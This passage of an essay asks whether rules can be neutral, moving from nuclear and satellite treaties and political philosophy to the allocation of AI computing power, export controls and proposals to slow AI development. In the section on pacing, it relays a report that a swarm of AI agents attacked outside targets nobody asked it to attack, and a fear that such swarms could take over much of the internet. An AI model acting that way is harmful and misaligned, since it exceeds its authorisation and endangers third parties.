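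The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that other states then tried to amend, which gave them something like a chair's power over the agenda. The states without nuclear weapons did win concessions, including a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of negotiations on disarmament, and a limit of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their main means of putting pressure on the five recognized nuclear powers. Any amendment, including a change to the 1967 cutoff date that determines which states count as nuclear powers, needs the consent of all five.

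Later events fit Riker's account. In 2017 countries dissatisfied with the treaty negotiated a new one that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the five has joined it. India stayed outside the 1968 treaty and tested weapons again in 1998. Ten years later the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on selling to countries that refuse full inspections. India had become important enough to get much of the benefit of membership without meeting the treaty's definition.

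The rule's unequal effects were its purpose, and nobody concealed this, since every government that signed could name the five countries.

### Votes in proportion to telephone calls

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, also had a voting formula that looked impartial. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the negotiations in its report *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win Cold War support in developing countries and needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

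The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

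Under the interim agreements of 1964, members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This seems a natural way to share control because the heaviest users have the most at stake, but it also favoured the United States, which made more international calls than any other country. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to the American total. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

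The United States could not do everything it wanted. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but could not stop it if the other three sided with the Americans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

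In return for favourable terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements came into force in 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 per cent | At most 40 per cent, whatever its use |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, a private company set up under American law | Intelsat itself, fully from 1979 |
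| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |
| One vote per country | In no body | In an Assembly of Parties |

The new terms fit Krasner's theory only partly. All the parties had expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to want a second negotiation. But Europe did not have its own satellite launcher until 1979, six years after the new terms took effect. The Americans lost their majority before they lost their technical lead, probably in large part because they had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. A weaker party can sometimes get better terms by fixing the date of the next negotiation while the stronger party still needs it to sign.

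According to Forethought, American negotiators chose weighted voting to preserve their country's control, so the evidence of intent is strong. There is no sign that they deceived anyone about the shares. At most, a formula based on use made American dominance look like a simple result of call volume.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically valuable mental work. The United States would keep primary control through weighted votes, but important decisions would need some allied support. A few close allies would sign interim agreements first, and other countries might join later with less access to the technology. Forethought claims only that this design could be feasible, not that such a project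 is desirable. It starts from the view that any feasible model must appeal to the United States, which in effect accepts Krasner's conclusion.

The report doesn't specify how votes would be allocated, and that choice would considerably affect each member's influence. In a project made up of the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, the United States would have a large majority of the votes if they were proportional to the computing power each country owns, but 20 per cent if each country had one vote. If votes were proportional to population, the United States would have about 58 per cent, Japan 21, Britain 12, Canada 7 and the Netherlands 3.

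The formula also determines which allies' votes matter. If important decisions required the American votes plus 12.5 per cent, as they did at Intelsat, then under the population rule the United States and Japan could pass anything, even if the other three objected. The Netherlands would have only 3 per cent of the votes, although the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace. Since it also has a strong fallback, the Netherlands would probably refuse the population rule or demand something in return for accepting it. As Forethought points out, the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which should get the allies better terms but may also slow the talks.

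A voting formula would also determine outcomes for countries without a vote, because the members would decide what the system may do, who may use it and how to share the income. Forethought suggests sharing benefits with non-members so that members do not become overwhelmingly dominant, but the members would decide how much to share.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post by one of the report's co-authors, recommends making any such institution explicitly temporary and notes that Intelsat's interim status helped bring other countries in. That worked partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AI helps build better AI, a leader's advantage could grow during the interim period, leaving its partners with weaker fallbacks at the second negotiation than at the first. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to promise a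 renegotiation if it expects its dominance to increase. It also asks whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. If nobody could, the interim shares might become permanent.

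## If every rule favours someone, can one rule still be more neutral than another?

Any voting formula that governments chose for an international AI project would favour some country, so pointing out that one formula has winners doesn't distinguish it from the others. The best objection to the critique of neutral rules is that if every rule has unequal effects, those effects alone are no reason to reject any particular one.

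The critic's own proposal, the New International Economic Order, also favours some countries, since its supporters meant it to help Ghana more than France. That may have been a good aim, but the Geneva economists could fairly reply that each side had picked the rules most likely to produce the world it wanted.

Equal effect is also hopeless as a standard, as Iwasa (2010) argues in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* with a numerical example that can be applied to a thermostat. Suppose Anna wants a shared office at 14 degrees and Ben wants it at 24. A setting of 19 leaves each of them 5 degrees from what they want. If Carla joins the office and wants 19, no setting is equally far from all three preferences. A setting of 200 would make the distances proportionally close, at 186, 176 and 181 degrees, but it would suit nobody. Governments face the same problem with millions of people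 who disagree about many things at once.

Iwasa concludes that political neutrality is almost impossible, but the example still allows comparisons. At 19 degrees nobody is more than 5 degrees from what they want, while at 24 Anna is 10 degrees away and Ben has exactly what he wants. Neither setting is neutral in effect, but 24 is more lopsided. So a critic can still object to a rule's unequal effects if she can name a workable alternative that spreads them more evenly. She also has to defend her way of measuring them, because a degree may matter more to Ben than to Anna if, for example, he is recovering from pneumonia.

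### Nozick on unequal benefit

Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a rule can be neutral even if it benefits some people much more than others. He was defending a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Such a state might look partial because some people end up richer than others under its rules, and different rules might have reversed their positions. Nozick answered with the example of a ban on rape. If only men were potential rapists and only women were potential victims, the ban would benefit women more than men, but it would be absurd for a would-be rapist to complain that it is sexist. People's right to control their own bodies is a reason for the ban whichever sex gains more from it.

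Nozick added the condition that lawmakers must have adopted the rule, or must keep it, for roughly the reasons that justify it, and not for its unequal benefits. He then asked how we should view a rule that has a good justification but survives because of whom it benefits, and he left the question open. The situation is common. A licensing exam for doctors may protect patients, while the doctors who lobby for it mostly want fewer competitors. The exam probably deserves to stay, but patients have good reason to want someone other than those doctors to set the pass mark.

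According to Nozick, calling a rule non-neutral "presupposes that it is unfair". On this account, we can't tell whether a rule is neutral from its effects, because we first have to know whether it is justified. This gives defenders of property law an answer to critics who point only to its effects. But if "neutral" means little more than "justified despite its unequal effects", calling property law neutral gives an opponent no new reason to accept it.

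The reply fails altogether if the justification assumes the baseline that people are arguing about. Nozick's discussion of rent control, a page earlier, is an example. A tenant pays $100 a month for a flat that would rent for $200 on the open market. Nozick suggests letting the tenant sublet it. The tenant could collect $200, pay the owner $100, rent another flat for $150 and be $50 a month better off, while the owner would receive the same rent as before. Nozick thinks people dislike this arrangement because it makes plain that rent control partly expropriates the owner.

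Rent control expropriates the owner only if she was entitled to the $200 market rent. Suppose she bought the flat when the controls were already in force and buyers expected them to last. Investors who want a 5 per cent return will pay $48,000 for a flat that brings in $2,400 a year but only $24,000 for one that brings in $1,200, so she paid $24,000. If the city then abolishes rent control, she gains $24,000 in value that she never paid for. Rent control is a gift to the tenant if the baseline is the market rent, but abolishing it is a gift to the owner if the baseline is the law when she bought. Saying that owners have a right to the market rent does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about that right. Evidence that rent control discourages building would help, since both sides can check it without first agreeing who is entitled to what.

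A ban on theft passes this test only in part. Epstein's argument about bigger harvests supports protecting whatever people hold, so it would support protecting equal holdings just as well, and it does not justify the particular holdings people have now. Nozick had a separate argument for those, his theory of how people may come to own things and pass them on, and his claim that the minimal state is neutral can be no stronger than that theory.

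Nozick also made a practical argument that rich people seek political power largely because the state can make them richer, so they would have little reason to capture a state with no favours to hand out. The argument is persuasive for subsidies and tariffs. But any state that enforces property rights has to decide whose titles count, and the companies that bribed Georgia's legislature in the 1790s were after land. Nozick's minimal state might have no land to sell, but people would still have reason to bribe its judges.

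### Raz and Arneson against the ideal

Joseph Raz doubted that neutrality between ways of life is possible, or that it is always desirable. Iwasa recounts an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally. The father is neutral either way, but the younger child can reasonably complain that this is unfair. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral.

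Raz also set out the argument that nobody can say which course is neutral. Uruguay had no dealings with Ethiopia or Somalia when they went to war. Suppose it could have sold them a commodity that only one of them was short of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering that country by doing nothing. Yet if Uruguay had begun to supply it with military materials after the fighting started, most people would have said that Uruguay had abandoned neutrality. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring countries' existing rational expectations about who would supply them provide the baseline. This works well for Uruguay, which had never traded with either side, but less well for rent control, where the tenant expected the controls to last and the owner may have expected them to end.

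Raz's main doubt concerned how much a neutral state would have to be neutral about. A country can stay out of a war by refusing to sell weapons to either side, even if it goes on selling food to one of them. But schools, taxes and working hours all affect whether people can live as they think best, so a state that wants to be neutral between ways of life can't treat any of its policies as irrelevant. Sadurski thought that most disputes are narrower than this. People who disagree about banning obscene books are arguing only about those books, and better sports facilities would not make up for an atheist government preventing a man from becoming a priest. Sadurski is right about many laws, so it makes sense to judge them one at a time. Property law is harder to judge separately, because it affects nearly everything a person does.

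Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003) examines the same ideal. One of its cases, which Patten reports, is a government that uses a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. Patten suggests that even if opera is worth encouraging, fans of musicals could object, because some of them will switch to opera and the shows that remain may become more expensive and worse. He admits that this unfairness is slight, and that a modest subsidy would be defensible if it saved opera from vanishing. So he and Arneson disagree less than the word "autopsy" suggests. For Patten, a departure from neutrality is serious mostly because of the burden it puts on people who get nothing in return.

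### Is "neutral" just a move in the game?

Stanley Fish, a literary critic who has also taught law, argued in *The Trouble with Principle* (1999) that there is no neutral ground and that people who claim to stand on it are making a rhetorical and political move. He accused liberals and conservatives equally. He objected to abstractions such as fairness and impartiality, which, as a First Things review with the same title as the book explains, people claim to define without serving any particular agenda. He did not object to people having convictions. According to *Principle, Pragmatism and Paralysis*, a partial defence of his view, he held that any commitment to free speech already contains a commitment to censoring some of it. For example, a university that values open debate will remove a student who shouts down every lecturer, and where it draws the line depends on what it thinks a university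 is for.

The critic Terry Eagleton, reviewing Fish's book for the London Review of Books, objected that Fish's scorn for impartiality itself comes from a particular time and culture, though Fish seems to think it holds everywhere. A simpler objection is that a political move can also be a good argument. For example, a defendant who asks for an impartial judge because she wants to win is still right to ask for one.

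If neutral principles are only tactics, as Fish suspects, people will drop them as soon as they stop helping. Many do, such as the politicians who defend a minority's right to block legislation until they are in the majority. But in 1977 the American Civil Liberties Union, which had no sympathy for neo-Nazis, went to court for their right to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived, and lost thousands of members because of it. Some people evidently do stand by a rule when it helps their enemies, so we can tell them apart from people who don't.

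### Islands and exits

In *The liberal archipelago*, Chandran Kukathas (2003) bases a free society on freedom of association. He gives up on both equal results and making every group liberal. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title compares a liberal society to a sea and the associations within it to islands. An association may be strict or devout, and it may discriminate by religion, race or sex. The society is liberal because people can form associations and move between them. Most liberals think this freedom is necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it sufficient.

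His framework has room for more ways of life than most, but not for all of them. A man who wants a wholly Catholic country can't have one, though he can have a Catholic island that his neighbours are free to leave.

How much the right to leave is worth depends on what people can take with them. Hutterites are Christians who farm in colonies and own their property in common. When a colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, they sued for a share of its assets, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim, so they left with nothing. If the law gave every leaver an equal share, the right to leave would be worded the same but worth far more, though some colonies might not survive. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the role and scope of the right depend on the group, the society outside it, and the position of the person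 who wants to leave.

In a debate with Kukathas in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016), the political theorist Jacob Levy argued that large private bodies, such as a university or the Catholic Church, come to look like states to the smaller groups inside them, with their own rules and officials. He would still require neutrality only of actual states, because private associations exist for a purpose. But a framework that restrains only governments does not restrain an association that has grown as powerful as one.

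### Equal treatment of unequal people

Patten prefers neutrality of treatment and describes three ways a state can achieve it. A government can apply general rules and otherwise keep out, as most do with free speech. It can provide what nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service that protects both synagogues and nightclubs. Or it can help each group separately, by building a skateboard park for some people and a swimming pool for others.

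To show why unequal help is unfair, he imagines a council that spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Lacrosse players would then be using the state to make other people pay for their hobby. A special tax on lacrosse would also be unfair, even if the money went to schools, because it would put a shared cost on people who happen to like one sport.

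Patten considers the objection that doing nothing while a bully beats up a weaker child is an odd way of not taking sides. He answers that citizens who already have a fair share of resources can be held responsible for wanting something unpopular or expensive. He concedes that equal treatment belongs to a wider theory of justice, in which people are owed fair resources rather than equal success, and that it "stands or falls" with that theory. An open auction treats all bidders alike, but on Patten's account that excuses the result only if the bidders had fair budgets.

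DeVries (2020) agrees that states cannot avoid giving some ways of life an advantage, but argues that theories that try to even out these advantages, including Patten's, fail to respect citizens as moral equals. He makes an exception for lotteries under limited conditions. A lottery gives equal chances only to those who may enter it, as Georgia's did.

### Four questions

Nobody has found a sense of "neutral" that sorts rules into two groups and satisfies everyone. A more modest approach is to compare rules in several respects. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, treats neutrality as having several dimensions, which concern consequences, justifications and intentions, so a rule can do well on one and badly on another. For ground rules, four questions do most of the work:

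1. Would the rule's makers keep it if the winners and losers changed places?
2. How wide a range of outcomes does it allow?
3. How far does the result depend on starting shares?
4. Can the losers see the reasons for the rule and reopen it?

One test of a rule is whether its makers would keep it if it worked against them. This test addresses Fish's suspicion and the case that Nozick left open. Since nobody can read minds, the evidence is usually what people did when their fortunes changed, as with the Civil Liberties Union. A rule that fails the test may still be a good rule, like the licensing exam, because the test is about the makers' intent.

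Kukathas's archipelago does well on the range of outcomes it allows. But a wide range is not always a merit. Stephen Douglas's plan to let settlers vote on slavery allowed more outcomes than a ban would have, including slavery. The main weakness of Patten's auction and the Hutterites' right to leave is that their outcomes depend on starting shares. Economists can often estimate this dependence by changing the shares and recalculating the result, as with the grain and cloth traders.

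Making the reasons for a rule public makes it harder to hide the real ones, and letting people reopen the rule limits the damage if the reasons turn out to be bad. These safeguards matter more if Iwasa is right that every defence of neutrality rests on some contested view of politics. Even if no justification can avoid favouring someone, the losers can still expect to hear the real one and have a way to answer it.

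### Keeping left, and votes for landowners

A law that everyone must drive on the left is highly neutral. If drivers are starting from scratch, hardly anyone cares which side they use, so there are no winners and losers to swap. People can still drive to any destination, and a rich driver gains no more from the rule than a poor one. The rule's purpose, preventing collisions, is obvious.

A rule about which side of the road to drive on is less neutral once people own cars. In 2009 Samoa moved from the right to the left so that people could import cheaper used cars from Australia and New Zealand. Families with relatives in those countries gained. People who already owned cars built for driving on the right lost, and so did bus operators, because the doors of their buses now opened onto the middle of the road. The government had an independent reason for the change, cheaper cars, and argued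 for it in public against organised opposition.

A land requirement for voting names nobody and applies the same test to everyone. From 1430 to 1832, voters in English counties needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year. The jurist William Blackstone defended this rule in the 1760s, arguing that very poor people had "no will of their own" and would vote as their masters told them. This was a real concern, since people voted in public and a landlord could punish a tenant who voted against his wishes. A landowner who believed this argument might have supported the rule even if he had lost his land.

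But Blackstone's reason takes the disputed baseline for granted, because tenants depended on landlords only as long as landlords owned the land. A secret ballot would also have solved the problem without excluding anyone. Britain introduced one in 1872 but kept property or residence tests that shut out many working men until 1918. These tests outlasted their justification by 46 years, which suggests that many of the people who kept them liked the results.

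The result also depended almost entirely on who already owned land. In a county of 1,000 adults where 100 own enough land to vote, 51 people can decide an election. The rule did not dictate any particular law, but it narrowed the range of likely ones. In 1815 a Parliament dominated by landowners kept foreign wheat off the market until the price at home reached 80 shillings a quarter, which made bread more expensive. The rule and Blackstone's defence of it were public, but the people it excluded had no vote with which to change it. They could petition and riot, and Parliament widened the franchise in 1832 partly because it feared worse unrest.

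## What would rules on computing power and AI companies settle in advance?

The land requirement for voting favoured people who already owned land, and a limit on computing power could likewise favour companies that already own chips. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies roughly 10 per cent. Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because only a few companies design the best ones and only a few factories can make them. So far governments have used controls on chips and computing power to decide which developers owe safety duties and which countries may buy chips. There is no general limit on how much computing power anyone may use. In 2026, however, several people, including the head of a leading AI company, called for slower development, which would need some rule about who may run what.

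### Which developers owe duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing how they manage catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law, which uses the same revenue test, takes effect in January 2027.

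A threshold favors developers below it, though it doesn't change how many chips anyone has. Lawmakers openly wanted this advantage, since small companies can least afford the paperwork and are least likely to build the most dangerous systems.

The European threshold has a more partisan history. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on these models, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. The compromise applied the stricter duties to models above a threshold that only one or two American models had clearly crossed at the time. This suited Mistral, but a lawmaker who cared only about the most powerful systems might have chosen the same threshold.

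Many more companies have since crossed the threshold. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, from about a dozen developers. A fixed threshold applies first to the leading companies and then to others as they reach the same scale, by which time the leaders have compliance departments. The European Commission can raise the threshold, which would help the later companies most.

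A revenue test avoids some of this, but an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that startups dispute whether it spares them. One likely reason is that large customers ask every supplier for the same safety documents, whatever the law requires.

### Who may buy the chips

Export controls name the countries they apply to, so in Hayek's terms they are closer to commands than to rules. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as a strategy of containment, driven partly by concern about AGI. President Trump continued it. His stated aim, in a January 2025 order quoted by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was to "maintain, obtain, and enhance our Nation's technological edge" over rivals.

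The Biden administration's last version, also from January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to a middle tier that included India and Switzerland. It also required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. According to Rhodium Group's analysis of the policy, *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one purpose was to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May.

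They took a different approach in January 2026, when a new rule let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, as American customers buy. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much computing power as China, and argues that the rule does not protect that advantage. Suppose the United States has 10 units and China has 1. If the 50% limit applied to all new chips and American buyers added 10 units, China could add 5. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 3.3:1, even though American buyers got twice as many new chips.

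The latest rule dates from 16 November 2026 and aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia now needs permission to get American chips, while an American competitor there does not. The exemption has a security reason, because Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them an advantage over local rivals.

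The main purpose of these controls is openly to keep China behind, and American AI developers benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has supported them as one of the steps needed to ensure that "America stays ahead". Nvidia loses sales. Contrary to what Washington wanted, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

### A cap of 100 units

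Suppose that governments agree to cap the world's computing power at 100 units and to require a permit for running AI chips. Country A holds 70 units today, has 340 million people and produces 26 per cent of the world's income. Country B holds 15 units, has 1.4 billion people and produces 17 per cent. All other countries together hold 15 units, have 6.3 billion people and produce 57 per cent.

| Rule for sharing the permits | Country A | Country B | Everyone else |
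|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, by present holdings | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Equal shares per person | 4 | 17 | 78 |
| Auction, if bids follow national income | 26 | 17 | 57 |

Each rule is general and names no country. Yet A's share ranges from 4 permits to 70 depending on the rule, and the rest of the world's from 15 to 78. Only B's share stays almost the same.

These figures are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's 2025 count of large AI computing clusters, which covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, put 75 per cent of it in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Grandfathering would also have to specify whether countries or companies receive the permits. *Why America Wins*, an analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 per cent, the same as China's. If permits had gone to companies,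 Google would therefore have received about as many as all of China. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced computing power.

An auction could also be more lopsided than the table suggests, because AI companies do not bid in proportion to national income. In April 2026 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. If those five were the only bidders and bid in proportion to their planned annual spending, the American companies would win about 97 of the 100 permits.

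If holders can sell their permits, the chips may stay where they are. A's data centres already exist, so A's companies would probably buy most of the permits from whoever received them, as Coase's theorem predicts. The rule then determines who gets the money. Suppose a unit costs $20 billion a year to run, and scarcity under the cap raises its rental price to $30 billion. Each permit is then worth $10 billion a year, and all 100 are worth $1 trillion. Grandfathering gives A's permit holders $700 billion, or about $2,060 per resident of A, and gives the rest of the world about $24 a person. Equal shares give everyone on earth about $124.

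An auction raises the same trillion dollars, but people who agree to hold one must still decide who receives the money. If every person gets an equal refund, the result is the same as giving everyone equal permits. If each country keeps what its own companies pay, A's treasury collects most of the money that A's companies would have kept under grandfathering.

Country A has 70 units without an agreement, so it would probably refuse equal shares unless it badly wanted the cap. Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty with emissions, and some proposed a compromise called contraction and convergence, which starts with grandfathering and moves in steps to equal shares. If the shift took 20 years, A would hold about 37 permits after ten. The compromise depends on A keeping its promise for the second ten years, when its companies would still want the permits.

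The date on which holdings are measured also matters. If governments announced that permits would be based on holdings at the end of next year, companies would spend the year buying chips. The nuclear treaty avoided this problem by using a date that had already passed. For computing power, a past date would protect the companies that were ahead on that date.

### What free permits did in Europe

The European Union has run a carbon market since 2005, in which power plants and factories need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At first governments gave nearly all the permits away, mostly in line with past emissions. They did so openly, to win industry's consent and to keep factories from losing business to foreign competitors.

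Power companies profited from permits they had received for free. Suppose a coal plant emits one tonne for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and permits trade at €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up a permit that the owner could have sold, so she runs the plant only if the price of electricity covers her fuel plus €20. Customers pay the extra €20 and she keeps it. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in 2006 that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60 and 100 per cent of the permit price.

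Governments also gave out too many permits, partly because they relied on companies' own emissions forecasts. When this became clear in 2006, the price collapsed, and by the end of 2007 it was close to zero. From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits at auction, although several poorer member states could keep giving some away. Heavy industry still receives many for free, and the EU plans to phase out free permits by 2034 for the sectors its new carbon tariff covers.

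A cap on computing power could repeat both mistakes. AI companies know more about their future needs than any regulator does, and the ones with free permits could charge customers the scarcity price. Grandfathering need not last, since power companies in the European market lost most of their free permits within eight years. But those companies faced pressure from customers and rival energy sources, and a company whose free permits had helped it build the world's most capable AI might be harder to overrule.

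### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

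He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argues that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, notes that the letter was signed by individual employees, not companies.

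Critics asked who would benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicted that regulation would crush startups that could not afford to comply, and might hurt the free, open models that compete with Anthropic's. It also questioned the evaluators' independence, citing ties between Anthropic and a funder of METR, which tests AI models.

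The magazine says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. If every company paid that much, evaluation would take 0.4 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 40 per cent at one earning $500 million. A regulator could avoid this disparity by matching the amount of evaluation to the size of the company, but some costs, such as securing a model against theft, do not shrink in proportion.

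China's state-run Global Times made a similar complaint about countries, accusing Amodei of seeking to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants to keep the controls on chips, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese official would reasonably read this as an offer to slow down while staying behind.

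Whether a slowdown protects Anthropic from American rivals depends on the form the slowdown takes. Suppose we could score capability, and the leading company scored 100, its closest rival 90 and a newcomer 60.

- If every company must stop where it is, the scores stay at 100, 90 and 60, and the leader keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts.
- If nobody may go above 100, the rival and the newcomer can catch up, and the lead disappears.
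- If nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year, the leader and the rival both move at the limit, and the gap between them stays at 10.
- If nobody may improve by more than 10 per cent a year, the gap widens. After five years the leader is at 161 and the rival at 145.

So the critics are right about some slowdowns but wrong about a common ceiling. A ceiling holds back the leader most, especially if AI is speeding up its own development, because the leader would otherwise pull away. Its one drawback for newcomers is that they will find it harder to raise money if they can hope to match the leader but never beat it.

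Another proposal, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research, according to a summary of his interview by Rodriguez and Cox. A company with 1,000 units could use 200 for research and one with 100 units could use 20, so the larger company would keep its tenfold advantage. A startup with no product yet has no customers to serve, so it could use only a fifth of its chips. Unless the rule exempted small companies, it would block the usual way into the industry.

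Amodei answers that he wants the law to bind every frontier company, and that voluntary standards are a stopgap because legislation takes time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including tests and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

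His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. Their support weakens the charge that pacing serves only Anthropic, but not the charge that it serves a few large companies. Support from people outside these companies is better evidence that the reasons for pacing are convincing without the profits. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for American regulation on the ground that it would reduce the risk of human extinction. It adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

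Amodei's record from when Anthropic was behind is one test of his sincerity. He supported regulation before his company took the lead. In 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, he asked the Senate for mandatory testing and auditing of AI models. But he now writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, and he called for a slowdown only when Anthropic had the most to protect. He explains that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, which is plausible and fits the timing as well as self-interest does. He says openly that he intends to preserve America's lead, but the evidence doesn't show that he intends to shut out American competitors.

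By late November 2026 the United States still had no binding limit on the pace of AI development. Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an international limit is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project. It describes what its writers think governments should do and is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

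Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the project, describes the arrangement. The American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which they can do because nearly all the important designers and factories are in their own countries or countries under their influence. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and expect to find about 98.5 per cent. All of these chips go into licensed data centres that both countries may inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, but under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

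A common ceiling makes the two countries' best models equal, but not their computing power. If country A has 70 units of computing power and country B has 15, and both run models at the ceiling, country A can run 4.7 times as many copies. This hardly matters for a single chatbot conversation, but it could matter a great deal in war, or in research, where each copy could work as a researcher. Equality under Plan A would therefore depend on how the two governments shared out new chips as well as on the ceiling.

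Plan A also limits how fast AI can make the two economies grow. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore keep the fastest growth inside special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

China gains most from the ceiling, because it is behind and the ceiling gives it a tie. The blog lists this among China's reasons to agree. The United States gives up its lead and gets protection against a dangerous race. Other countries, with six billion people, would live under a rule that the United States and China had negotiated. They agree to follow the rules as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and in return they receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The blog calls their inclusion a nice gesture but not strictly necessary,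 which matches Krasner's theory of power.

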